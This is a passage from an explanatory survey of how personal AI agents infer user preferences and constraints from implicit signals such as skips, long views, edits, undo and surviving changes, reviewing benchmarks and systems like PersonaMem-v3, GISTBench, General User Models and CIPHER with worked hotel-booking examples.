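| Skip: scrolls past a central hotel | The user didn't want it at that moment | Hurry, a dull photo, a hotel they already know |
| Long view: keeps its page open for six minutes | Something on the page held their attention | They left the desk, or were hunting for a hidden fee |
| Save: adds it to a list | They want to find it again | They are still comparing, or saved it for a friend |
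| Purchase: books it | They accepted it at that price over the alternatives they knew | A need specific to one trip, or a booking for someone else |
| Stated rejection: "nothing above a bar again" | They don't want it, and often why | Annoyance after one bad night, or a limit meant for one trip |

An agent can learn little from one skip, as the Bayesian calculation used for the Porto booking shows. Suppose a user skips half of the posts on topics they like. Even if they skip every post on topics they dislike, one skip only doubles the odds that they dislike the topic. If they skip 70% of those posts, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.4. A like can change the odds far more because likes are rare. If the user likes 5% of the posts on favourite topics and 0.5% of the others, one like multiplies the odds that the topic is a favourite by ten.

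Skips are weak evidence largely because people skip so much. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark for personal agents from a social-media log in which 63.8% of all events were skips. Repeated skips help only if they are independent. If each skip raised the odds of dislike by a factor of 1.4, ten independent skips would multiply them by about 29. But a user in a hurry skips everything, and then ten skips are little more evidence than one. Checking what else the user skipped in the same few minutes would help distinguish dislike from hurry.

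Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) built *GISTBench* to test how well language models infer interests from short-video histories. They accept an interest if the model can cite two explicit positive events, three long views, or one explicit positive event and two long views. They reject it if the cited events include more than three skips or more than two explicit dislikes. They require more long views than explicit events because a video may have kept playing while the user did something else.

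Two of their precautions would suit any agent. A second language model checks whether each cited event is relevant to the interest, so the first model can't use loosely related videos as evidence. They also group similar interests before scoring, so that "NBA trade rumours" and "NBA free agency news" don't count as two discoveries. But the rule limiting skips counts only the ones the model cites, so a model can stay under the limit by leaving skips out. An agent should search separately for events that count against the interest.

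Fostiropoulos and colleagues compared their scores with a survey of 593 real users and found a correlation of 0.67. Raising or lowering each threshold by one left the ranking of the tested models stable. That makes the ranking trustworthy, but it doesn't show which threshold describes a user most accurately.

### A worked case: PersonaMem-v3

Jiang and colleagues took 200 users from this data, who together produced more than a million events over 30 days. Only about 5% of the events were explicit. For each like, dislike or long view, a language model writes up to three candidate preferences, links them to the post's hashtags and gives each an initial confidence. The researchers let the model propose too many preferences at this stage because the next stage removes most of them.

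The pipeline turns skips into an explicit dislike only when they form a strong pattern, such as a user scrolling past many similar posts in a short time. All other skips stay in the history without affecting the profile.

The pipeline then merges similar candidate claims and scores each one against the whole history. Each explicit event that supports a claim adds 1 point, and each implicit one adds 0.5. Contrary events weaken the claim. A claim enters the profile only if it has enough points and its initial confidence was at least 0.75 for a like or 0.55 for a dislike.

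| Type of claim | Points needed | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting preference, explicit evidence | 20 | 20 likes, saves or similar |
| Lasting preference, implicit evidence | 50 | 100 long views |
| Short-term intent | 3 | 3 explicit events or 6 long views |

Suppose the Porto traveller also uses this app and likes a video tagged with Lisbon, quiet streets and rooftop bars. The three readings of that like might compare as follows, using invented numbers.

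| Reading | Initial confidence | Support elsewhere in the log | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is planning a trip to Lisbon (short-term) | 0.80 | 2 saves, 3 long views | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | Kept |
| Prefers quiet places (lasting) | 0.78 | 12 likes, 14 long views | 12 + 7 = 19 | Dropped |
| Likes rooftop bars (lasting) | 0.60 | Irrelevant, because the confidence is below 0.75 | | Dropped |

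The preference for quiet places fails with 26 supporting events, while the trip to Lisbon passes with five. This is reasonable because people usually plan a trip for only a few weeks, so the evidence has little time to build up. A wrong guess about a trip also does less damage than a wrong entry that stays in the profile for years, as long as the agent removes the trip from the profile once it is over.

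Jiang and colleagues found these values empirically and describe them as specific to their dataset. The two thresholds for lasting preferences, 20 explicit events and 100 long views, are similar shares of a user's events of each type. A user with 4,000 events has about 200 explicit ones and 1,250 long views, so the thresholds are 10% of the explicit events and 8% of the long views.

The same numbers would not work on a travel site, where someone who books four hotels a year, all of them quiet, would need five years to collect 20 points. Even for short-video data the right number is unsettled, since GISTBench accepts an interest based on a tenth as many explicit events.

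The lower confidence floor for dislikes would also need reconsidering, because it lets more mistaken dislikes into the profile. On a feed, such a mistake hides a few posts among thousands. But an agent that wrongly records "dislikes central hotels" may remove half of the reasonable options in Lisbon, and the user would never see them.

Another problem is that each of the 200 users is a composite of several people. To protect privacy, Fostiropoulos and colleagues pooled the histories of at least ten people with similar interests, shuffled them, and drew each synthetic user's events from the pool. Twenty likes for quiet places may therefore come from several people and be evidence about a group. A burst of skips may also combine events from people who were scrolling at different times.

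No one can ask a composite user whether the profile is right, either. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 recheck the finished benchmark items, which passed 96.6% of the checks on average. Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts matched GPT-5.5's 89.1% of the time. These checks test whether an item is well formed and depends on the user's history, but they can't establish that someone holds the preference.

### General User Models

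In PersonaMem-v3, a language model proposes the readings and a fixed rule adds up the points. The General User Model of Shaikh and colleagues, the system that inferred a need for a suit from a wedding invitation, has the language model do the weighing too. It works in this order:

1. **Observe.** When the user types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and a vision model describes it in text.
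2. **Audit.** The language model compares the new text with what the user normally shares and with whom, and blocks material such as bank passwords.
3. **Propose.** The model first explains what the observation suggests, then writes a statement about the user, and then gives a confidence from 1 to 10. It also rates how quickly the statement will go out of date.
4. **Retrieve.** A search finds earlier statements on the same subject, and the model sorts them into identical, similar and unrelated ones.
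5. **Revise.** The model rewrites the old and new statements together, in light of the evidence for each, and sets a new confidence. Statements that fall to zero stay on record, but searches leave them out by default.

In one example, the system had recorded that a user looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and then that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each statement had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model combined them into "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10. If each observation alone would raise an even starting belief to 0.6, two independent observations would raise it only to about 0.69, because their odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). The new statement is also broader than either of the old ones, which should have lowered its confidence.

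In their email study, Shaikh and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the system. One could revise statements but couldn't search for older ones on the same subject, and the other could do neither. Each participant supplied their last 200 emails and judged ten statements from each version. The full system was right 76% of the time, and the reduced versions were right almost as often. In direct comparisons, the full system won 62% of the time, compared with 46% and 42% for the reduced versions.

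The search made the confidence scores much more accurate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The full system scored 0.17. Without the search it scored 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating a confidence of 0.5. Most of the full system's errors came from underconfidence, which the researchers prefer to overconfidence because an agent that doubts a correct statement is more likely to be careful.

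They describe the full system as well calibrated, but its score is less impressive beside another simple benchmark. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.76, because 76% of them were right, would score 0.18. The system's highest confidence values were reliable, but as a whole its confidence values added little information beyond the overall success rate.

In a second study, five people ran the system on their own screens for five days, as part of an assistant that made suggestions. They judged 79% of the sampled statements to be right, but the Brier score worsened to 0.28. Assigning every statement a confidence of 0.79 would have scored 0.17. The errors again came from underconfidence, which a designer can correct by raising the confidence scores. Participants rated a quarter of the assistant's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two of the five asked to keep using it. All five knew the researchers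 or someone the researchers knew, so other users may judge it more harshly.

Some statements that participants confirmed are true of nearly everyone, such as that the person knows investments can lose money. A system can raise its accuracy by writing more statements like these. GISTBench guards against this by giving a second model the inferred interest and 50 videos, and asking it to pick out the videos the interest was inferred from. "Entertainment" fails this test because it fits too many of the other videos.

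One participant received a phishing email, and the system recorded its subject as the participant's own interest, with fairly high confidence. Only what users do with an email is evidence of what they want, because they don't choose what arrives. Requiring several independent events before recording an interest would have prevented this mistake, but it might not prevent a similar one after a month of spam.

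### Checking the confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if statements with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. An agent needs calibrated scores to use a fixed cutoff, such as the 0.75 in PersonaMem-v3. Language models are often poorly calibrated, and a more accurate model can be worse calibrated than a less accurate one.

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real reactions from a Luxembourgish news site. A model predicted a reader's next like or dislike of another person's comment, using between 3 and 72 of that reader's earlier reactions. The researchers treated the probability the model gave its answer as its confidence, and compared the model with a tally that predicts from the share of likes in the reader's history. The calibration error in the table is the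 average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the predictions into ten bands of confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Tally of the reader's past likes | 59.0% | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion parameters | 49.1% | 0.165 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion parameters | 53.6% | 0.200 |
| The larger model after training on other readers | 75.8% | 0.006 |

Without extra training, both models did worse than the tally on both measures. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one, but also more overconfident. Its average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, so its confidence barely distinguished good predictions from bad ones. After training on about 57,000 reactions from 3,247 other readers, the model was almost perfectly calibrated for readers it had never seen. Both models are small, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached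 68.7% accuracy without such training. Google doesn't expose that model's probabilities, so the researchers couldn't measure its calibration.

Asking a model to state its confidence in words has a different weakness, because the stated level may not track accuracy. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with the share of their recommended items that existed in the catalogue. Across twelve combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of real items ranged from 39% to 99%. Each model's average confidence was roughly the same across catalogues, at about 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral. Whether an item exists is a simpler question than whether a user wants it, but the result suggests that fixed cutoffs are risky. A cutoff of 0.75 would accept Mistral's average answer and reject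 Claude's, whatever the evidence.

A developer can calibrate the model's confidence scores by collecting a few hundred statements that users have confirmed or corrected, working out how often the model was right at each level of confidence, and using that rate in place of the model's score. This has to be repeated after changing the model or moving to a new kind of log.

### Should the model do the counting?

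Fostiropoulos and colleagues found that language models had trouble counting events and keeping track of their types. Part of the grading is counting, which an ordinary program could do instead. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) tested both arrangements on agents that choose between similar tools. For example, several coffee services could fill the request "order me a cappuccino", which doesn't specify the one the user prefers.

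The simulation had 50 users, each making 500 requests, and 60 tools in ten categories of six. Nine requests in ten named no tool, and the rest named one that wasn't the user's favourite. After each choice, the agent learned only whether it had picked the tool the user wanted. In one version, each user had a single favourite per category. In the other, users spread their choices over several tools in fixed proportions, so no agent could predict every choice.

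Some agents used only a language model, with different amounts of history in its prompt. Others used a table of success rates or a bandit algorithm, which also gives extra weight to tools the agent has rarely tried. A third group used the language model only to check whether the request named a tool. If it did, the agent used that tool. Otherwise, the table or the algorithm chose one. These are the results on new requests with GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models tested.

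| How the agent chooses | Single favourite | Spread choices |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no history | 24.3% | 24.8% |
| Model, five latest successes in the prompt | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Model, full success table in the prompt | 64.8% | 38.6% |
| Model, bandit's estimates in the prompt | 53.1% | 35.0% |
| Success table alone | 73.6% | 34.0% |
| Bandit alone | 81.0% | 40.3% |
| Success table, unless the request names a tool | 86.8% | 43.0% |
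| Bandit, unless the request names a tool | 86.9% | 47.3% |

An agent that uses a tool when the user names it, and otherwise guesses among six tools, would score 25%, so the model learned almost nothing from the five latest successes. The full table helped a good deal, but the model still did much worse than when a program applied the same kind of table and left the model only the requests that named a tool.

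To find out why, Gan and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, the bandit's estimates in four formats. On requests that named no tool, it passed over the top-rated tool 61% to 87% of the time. It was right 41% to 46% of the time when it followed the estimates, and only 12% to 17% of the time when it didn't. When explicitly told to pick the highest percentage, it still departed from the estimates 69% of the time. This instruction also made it worse at following requests that named a tool.

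Prose summaries did even worse. Two agents that regularly condensed the history into a description of the user or a set of notes scored 23.5% and 23.1%, no better than the 23.7% the same model scored without any history. Gan and colleagues point out that such descriptions work well for style and meaning but lose the proportions this task depends on.

Tests of four prompt formats on one mid-sized model are too little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that models can't apply such a rule reliably, whatever the prompt. With the full table in the prompt, GPT-5.2 reached 64.8% and Qwen3-30B reached 53.4%, so stronger models close part of the gap. The models also had to answer with only the name of a tool, whereas an agent that can run code could query the table.

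The simulation's design also favours counting, because each user chooses tools in fixed proportions and most requests contain no clue to the right one. When Gan and colleagues added a description of the right tool to a third of the ordinary requests, the bandit with the language model as a check scored 50.8%, and a language model given the five latest successes scored 50.6%. With a description in every request, the language model scored 93.9% and the bandit 62.5%, and the language model did nearly as well with no history. Similarly, for the Luxembourgish readers, the trained model beat a tally of past likes because it used the text of the comments, which the tally ignores.

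A count also depends on correct labels. In the tool experiment, a language model first assigned each request to a category. GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time overall but only 72.4% for shopping, partly because some tools in that category reported cryptocurrency prices and looked like finance tools. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy more than missing feedback did. Reversing 20% of the feedback reduced the best agent's accuracy from 45.6% to 37.4%, while withholding half of it reduced accuracy only to 42.8%. This supports leaving most skips out of the count, because recording a skip as a dislike may add an error, while ignoring it loses only a little information.

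It makes sense for the language model to propose interpretations of the events and match each event to them, and for a program to keep the totals and apply the thresholds. For the Lisbon request, the program is of little use because there is only one quiet booking and no central ones to count. The language model can still reread the two Porto pages and look for other differences between the hotels, such as whether they have a lift, that nobody had thought to count.

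## Reading preferences and constraints from a user's edits

When a user rewrites an agent's draft, the log holds both the rejected draft and its replacement. In the Porto calculation, the agent's belief depended heavily on whether the user had chosen between two hotels or among nine. An edit leaves less doubt about which options the user considered, because they had the draft in front of them when they changed it. Edits also arise from ordinary use. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that people fix a draft because they need the result, whereas developers usually have to pay annotators to compare two answers.

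The text before and after an edit doesn't show why the user made the change. They may have corrected an error, expressed a general preference, met a requirement of that document, or tried another wording to see how it reads. An agent that treats every edit as a general preference will soon fill the user's profile with preferences they don't have.

### One edit, several reasons

Suppose the agent drafts an email to a hotel in Lisbon, and the user cuts it from 58 words to 15 before sending it.

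| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | I hope this message finds you well. I am travelling to Lisbon for work and am considering your hotel for two nights. Could you tell me whether you have a room that faces away from the street? I would also be grateful to know how late reception is open. Thank you very much in advance for your help. |
| Sent | Do you have a room facing away from the street? How late is reception open? |

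| Reading of the edit | What the user would probably do next |
|---|---|
| Correction: the trip is a holiday, so "for work" was wrong | Leave an accurate draft alone, whatever its length |
| Taste: they like short emails | Cut the next draft too, whoever it is for |
| Need of this email: a hotel desk only needs the questions | Cut a draft to another hotel, but not one to a colleague |
| Trial: they wanted to see how a short version reads | Put some of the text back before sending |

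The user sent the short version, which is evidence against the idea that the edit was a trial. The correction explains why the user cut the second sentence but not why they cut the thanks, so they probably had at least one other reason.

To tell whether the user likes short emails or this one just needed cutting, the agent has to see what they do with an accurate, full-length draft to a colleague. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.40 that the user likes short emails. A user who does would cut such a draft 80% of the time, and one who doesn't would cut it 20% of the time. If the user cuts the draft, the probability rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73. If they leave it alone, it falls to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.48) = 0.14.

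If the agent writes the colleague's email short from the start, it learns much less. Most users would probably send a short, accurate email without editing it, whether or not they prefer short ones, so the probability stays near 0.40.

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) describes a common scheme for classifying edits, which first separates surface edits from those that change the meaning. Surface edits improve formatting or fluency, for example by fixing grammar or spelling. Edits that change the meaning elaborate by adding information, verify by correcting facts or adding citations, or simplify by removing redundancy and complexity.

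These labels help an agent set aside edits that are unlikely to reflect taste, such as a corrected date. They don't show why the user cut the pleasantries from the email, because the cut is a simplification whether the user likes short emails or was only being brief for a busy hotel desk. The labels describe how an edit changes a text, but the agent also needs to know whether the user would make the same kind of edit again.

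Lan and colleagues also describe practical difficulties. One saved revision can contain many edits, but most existing work gives each edit a single intention. Automatic labelling can fail when a model moves to a new kind of text, and language models give inconsistent labels. Comments on changes help because they give the reason directly. If a user makes a large cut and comments "they only need the questions", an agent can avoid most of the guessing about why.

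### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which an agent describes a user's preference in words and improves the description as the user edits. Their algorithm for it, CIPHER, works in rounds:

1. The user supplies a context, such as an article to summarize.
2. CIPHER converts the context into a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and uses it to find the closest earlier contexts. The researchers tried one and five.
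3. If it retrieves several, the language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description.
4. The model writes a draft and follows that description.
5. The user edits the draft or leaves it as it is.
6. If the edit is larger than a small threshold, the model writes a new description of the preference that best explains it. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft.
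7. CIPHER stores the description with the context.

The user can read and correct the stored descriptions. The underlying model stays unchanged, which avoids the expense of training a separate model for every user and keeps the model's safety test results valid.

The agent's penalty in each round is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the user's version. Changing "Thank you very much" to "Thanks" takes one substitution and three deletions, so the distance is four when counted in words. Gao and colleagues counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and added up the penalties over all rounds.

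The researchers tested CIPHER on two tasks of 200 rounds each, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4 served as both the agent and the simulated user. The user's preferences depended on where the document came from, which the agent was never told. For example, the preference for Wikipedia pages was brief bullet points with parallel structure, and for news articles it was a playful story for young children. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to edit drafts directly, it changed even those that already met the preference, so they had it first decide whether a draft needed editing.

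| Method | Total edit distance, summaries | Total edit distance, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, learned in the first rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, five similar contexts | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Agent told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

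CIPHER reduced the user's edits to summaries from about 241 tokens per document to 165, compared with only 33 for an agent that already knew the preference. On emails, a version of CIPHER that compared contexts differently did best, with 8,391 tokens of edits in total, 73% fewer than without learning. An agent that applied one preference to every document made the user edit summaries more than an agent that learned nothing. This is the same mistake as shortening every email because the user once shortened an email to a hotel.

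The stored descriptions were less accurate than the reduction in editing suggests. For summaries, CIPHER's description was closest to the true preference for that kind of document 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For emails, the version with the lowest edit distance was right 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A low edit distance is therefore weak evidence that the agent has correctly inferred the user's preferences.

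CIPHER kept one wrong detail in its inferred preference for most of the experiment. The simulated user wanted summaries of paper abstracts in the style of a tweet, with emojis. By round 20, CIPHER had recorded a preference for bullet points with emojis, and the record still included bullet points in round 193. They may have remained because a bulleted summary could satisfy the rest of the preference, so the user had no reason to remove them.

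Step 6 makes such errors hard to correct. When the user barely edits a draft, CIPHER also stores the description it used as the preference for that context. The rule is reasonable, since a model asked to explain an almost unchanged draft would conclude that the user has no preference. But it records the agent's guess as the user's preference whenever the user tolerates the result. In the email example, the agent would store "likes short emails" again each time it sent one. The prompts in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) carry a similar risk, because the model must infer preferences from the changes a user made "(or not made)" and then emphasize those preferences strongly in the next summary. It would be safer to mark a description as untested when the only evidence for it is that the user left the draft mostly unchanged.

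PRELUDE also assumes that a preference drives all of the user's edits in a round, so the simulation contained no users who were correcting facts or trying things out. People took part only in two small checks. In the first, seven evaluators compared CIPHER's summaries with those of the agent that had past edits in its prompt, and preferred CIPHER's in 73% of comparisons. In the second, three people edited summaries to match a preference that the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from the agent that was given the preference. Neither check shows whether CIPHER can find a person's own preference.

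### Edits as examples, comparisons or costs

A developer with many edits can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its own parameters change. Misra and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

- **Examples to copy.** The model learns to produce the user's final version.
- **Preferences.** The model learns to make the final version more likely relative to the draft.
- **Rewards.** A second model learns to predict how much editing a draft will need, and the first learns to write drafts that need little.

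Their theory describes the user by the probability q that they turn one text into another. It assumes that for any two texts A and B,

q(A → B) / q(B → A) = π*(B) / π*(A)

where π* is the ideal model for this user, and π*(B) is the probability that it would write B. If the ideal model is four times as likely to write the short email as the long one, the user is four times as likely to shorten the long version as to lengthen the short one. Edits that people make as trials fit this poorly, because the user may go back and forth between versions without preferring either. The assumption also strains when the reason for an edit is missing from the context, such as a phone call in which the hotel asked for brief messages.

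Copying users' edited texts works well if users edit drafts all the way to their ideal version. In the theory, γ is the smallest probability that a user does this in one edit. After one round of editing, the distance between the model's output and the ideal is at most 1 − γ times what it was. With γ = 0.9, at most a tenth of the distance remains, but with γ = 0.2, as much as 80% may remain. More data won't remove this error, because the model is copying texts that users left unfinished.

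Treating edits as preferences avoids that problem, since the final version only has to be better than the draft. But the method needs data covering the range of texts the model might later produce, and it can go wrong when the trained model's outputs differ greatly from the drafts that users edited.

The reward method doesn't need the assumption about q. It works best when a simple rule predicts how much users will edit and the original model already writes good drafts reasonably often. Edit distance is an odd measure of quality, because correcting the arrival date in a hotel email changes one or two tokens, while removing harmless pleasantries changes dozens. A model trained to minimize editing will therefore learn more from the pleasantries. Misra and colleagues analysed this method but didn't run it because it was too difficult to implement.

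They tested the other two on CIPHER's tasks, with 20,000 simulated edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. A "strong" user applied all of their preferences in every edit, while a "weak" user applied only some. All the models then wrote for a strong user. The table gives edit distance as a fraction of the draft's length. The last column gives each method's largest gap from the best one, averaged over three runs.

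| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Edits as examples | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Edits as preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Both in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Separate models, chosen during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

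As the theory predicts, copying edits helped much more when they came from a strong user. For summaries, a model that copied a weak user's edits was hardly better than one with no training. Treating edits as preferences worked well for emails, but with a strong user's edits it produced worse summaries than no training. Models trained this way or on both signals at once also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring.

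Training on both signals at once reduced the editing of summaries by about 60% or more compared with either method alone, but it did worse than preferences alone on emails with weak training edits. The last method trains several models, including the combined one, and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them according to how much the user edits. It was not the best in any of the four settings, but it never failed badly. Its worst case was the smallest, but only slightly smaller than that of the combined training run, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

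For an agent that serves one person, the size of the dataset matters more than the choice among these methods. Few people will edit 10,000 drafts, so fine-tuning is better suited to the shared habits of a company or profession. An agent can start inferring written preferences, as CIPHER does, from a single edit.

### What the user leaves alone

Edits reveal what a user wanted to change, but many implicit constraints are about what should stay the same. Users rarely mention these because nothing has gone wrong yet. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) showed how an agent could infer some of them from the situation it finds when it starts work.

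In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room. Suppose she crossed the room five times and, if she didn't care about the vase, had an even chance of knocking it over each time. The vase would then have had a 1 in 32 chance of surviving. If she does care, it would almost certainly survive, so the intact vase is strong evidence that the robot should walk around it.

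The researchers' algorithm does this for every history that could have led to the present state:

P(present state | what Alice wants) = sum over possible histories of P(history that ends in this state | what Alice wants)

It uses the noisy-rational model to estimate how likely Alice was to take each action. It then searches for the preferences that make the present state most likely and adds them to the robot's explicit instructions.

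Shah and colleagues compared this with simpler rules that penalize change. One rule was to keep everything as close as possible to how the robot found it. In a room with a moving toy train, a robot following this rule immediately broke the train so that it would stay in place. In another test, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the train running. The new algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run, so the robot put in the second battery. The other rules treated using that battery as damage to avoid.

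The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she did, and the robot walked straight through it. The same applies to documents. If a user has revised every sentence around a refund clause and left the clause alone, they probably want to keep it. But a clause in an appendix they never opened may be unchanged only because they never read it.

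The user deleted or rewrote almost all of the agent's draft of the Lisbon email, but kept the question about a room facing away from the street. This supports the preference for quiet that the agent inferred from the Porto booking, and does so more strongly than if the user had sent the draft unchanged. It is still weaker evidence than a question the user wrote unprompted, because the agent suggested this one.

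The original method needed a complete model of how the environment works and a hand-written list of the features that might matter. Jeon and colleagues note that an agent could also treat the present state directly as a choice among all the states people could have left behind. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a model to simulate human actions backwards in time. Given a single moment from a physics simulation, their algorithm could reproduce the skill that led to it. Neither study used documents or folders. Before changing a file, a language model could at least make the same comparison informally, by identifying which parts the user had every opportunity to change but didn't.

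### Constraints the user has confirmed

An inference of this kind is a guess, and a wrong constraint can block useful work for a long time. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, proposes a list of constraints that admits an entry only after the user has confirmed that some output meets it. The proposal has four requirements:

1. The user's confirmation of an output, rather than their first statement of the constraint, creates the entry.
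2. Each entry includes a check that can test later outputs. If no check is possible, the system marks the entry as unverified.
3. When a later output breaks a constraint, the system reports this in terms of something the user can observe.
4. The user can remove entries, and each one shows when the user established it.

For the Lisbon email, an entry might read "Emails to hotels contain at most 20 words" and list a word count as the check and the sent email as the origin. "Sound friendlier" would be recorded as unverified. Unlike a record of every instruction, a record that requires confirmation leaves out limits that the user tried and then disliked.

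Sato developed the idea from eighteen public accounts by people who had built software with AI. In one, the system dropped a rule for handling currency that the user had already confirmed. The user could read very little of the code and noticed only because fractional amounts appeared. The third requirement addresses such cases, since a message about a changed variable would not have helped this user.

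Current models seem to keep constraints from one request to the next, at least in short tests. Sato told Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 to store money as whole cents, made an unrelated request, and then inspected the code. The code still followed the constraint in all 15 trials that could be judged. It also did so in all eight judgeable trials where the second request was to restructure the code. With so few trials, the true loss rate after an unrelated request could still be as high as about 18%. The trials were also much shorter than the projects in the accounts, where some constraints disappeared hundreds of turns after users set them.

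According to their documentation, none of twelve existing mechanisms for storing instructions or memories met all four requirements. The ten commercial ones keep instructions as prose, with no check attached and no report when the agent breaks one. Nobody has built or tested the proposed list. It would also miss any constraint that never comes up, such as one about the vase that Alice never walked past. An agent could use the untouched parts of a document to suggest constraints, and add them to the list only when the user agrees.

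### Undo and survival

Users will not confirm most of what they accept, so an agent also needs evidence of commitment that takes no extra work from them. Undoing a change and keeping it are both useful evidence, although neither is as clear as it looks.

A user who undoes an agent's change has rejected the result, but may still want what the agent was trying to do. *ECHO* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a slide editor that shows its plan and waits for approval before changing anything. The 14 participants approved about four in five plans and used undo 1.7 times per task on average, typically because an element had landed slightly away from where they wanted it. Rejecting a plan probably means that the user disagrees with what the agent intends to do, whereas approving a plan and then undoing the change may mean that the user wants the same thing done more precisely. An agent that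 records both as dislikes will stop moving elements that the user wanted moved.

People can also reject a change without using undo. On Wikipedia, a later editor may rewrite a paragraph in a way that removes an earlier change without formally reverting it. For this reason, Franzmeyer, Shtedritski and colleagues (2024), in *HelloFresh*, didn't count an edit as accepted just because nobody had reverted it. They required the paragraph to stay unchanged through at least

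N = 2 + L/10

later, unrelated edits to the article, where L is its number of paragraphs. An article with 40 paragraphs needs six such edits. Longer articles need more because they attract more editing, and much of it happens far from the paragraph in question. A reverted edit counted as rejected only if the paragraph then stayed unchanged in the same way, and the researchers discarded edits that met neither condition.

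Counting edits makes more sense than counting days, because a passage can survive for a month simply because nobody opened the document. The numbers in the formula came from trial and error and manual inspection, so another kind of document would need its own. A private report may also have only one editor to notice a bad paragraph, whereas Wikipedia has many. For a single user, the agent could count only edits near the passage, or later sessions in which the user had the passage on screen.

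If a change survives several such sessions, the user probably wasn't just trying it out. But its survival can't show whether the user prefers it or that document requires it, because they would keep it either way. The Lisbon email will stay short because the user has already sent it. To find out whether they like short emails, the agent still needs the draft to the colleague.

### Style rules from edit histories

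Several systems from 2026 turn a user's past changes into rules for later work. *Promptile* (2026) keeps reusable fragments of a user's prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one. If the user repeatedly rewrites a kind of preference, the system keeps the new version and offers it first in similar contexts. It gives a fragment lower priority in contexts where the user has often removed it, which is safer than deleting it everywhere.

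Fu and colleagues' slide editor acts on much less evidence. After a user recoloured all titles red once, it suggested the same red again. One action is weak evidence of a habit, but a suggestion is easy to ignore. In interviews before the researchers built the system, one product manager estimated that she spent about 40% of her authoring time repairing inconsistencies between slides. Participants wanted tools to remember general styles, such as fonts and margins, and local patterns, such as a coloured box for the main point on every slide. Another participant said of existing AI tools, "One wrong font and I'm checking everything." Users could therefore lose more time to a wrongly inferred rule than it takes to correct the error.

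In the later test, participants took an average of 13.2 minutes to finish a set of slides with the editor, compared with 17.8 minutes using PowerPoint and ChatGPT. They mostly used the style memory to keep fonts, colours and headings consistent, and rarely for creative suggestions. The researchers didn't test the editor without its memory, so the time saved may have come from other features, such as clicking on an element instead of describing it.

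*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a system that records the reason for a change along with the change itself. Writers put requests to an AI agent in the document, next to the relevant text, and Reactant stores each request with the text before and after. Three researchers used it for more than four months, each making at least 100 requests across at least three projects. One asked an agent to search the history for recurring instructions. The agent found repeated requests to avoid certain words and em dashes, and wrote them up as a style rule for future drafts. The researcher enjoyed this kind of experiment and later built other tools from the same records.

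The agent had an easier task here than CIPHER because the user had stated the preference in words several times, in more than one revision. But 23 of the 62 saved states in the history of the introduction to Xiao's own paper came from changes made outside the system, such as manual edits, with no request to explain them. The three users were also colleagues of the developer, and their accounts don't show whether the style rule improved later drafts.

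Xiao plans to show authors each proposed rule beside the requests it came from, so that they can revise it before the agent adopts it. The researcher with the style rule already did something similar. When a sentence looked puzzling, the researcher asked an agent why it was worded that way, then checked the answer against the recorded history.

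## Telling trial from decision within one session

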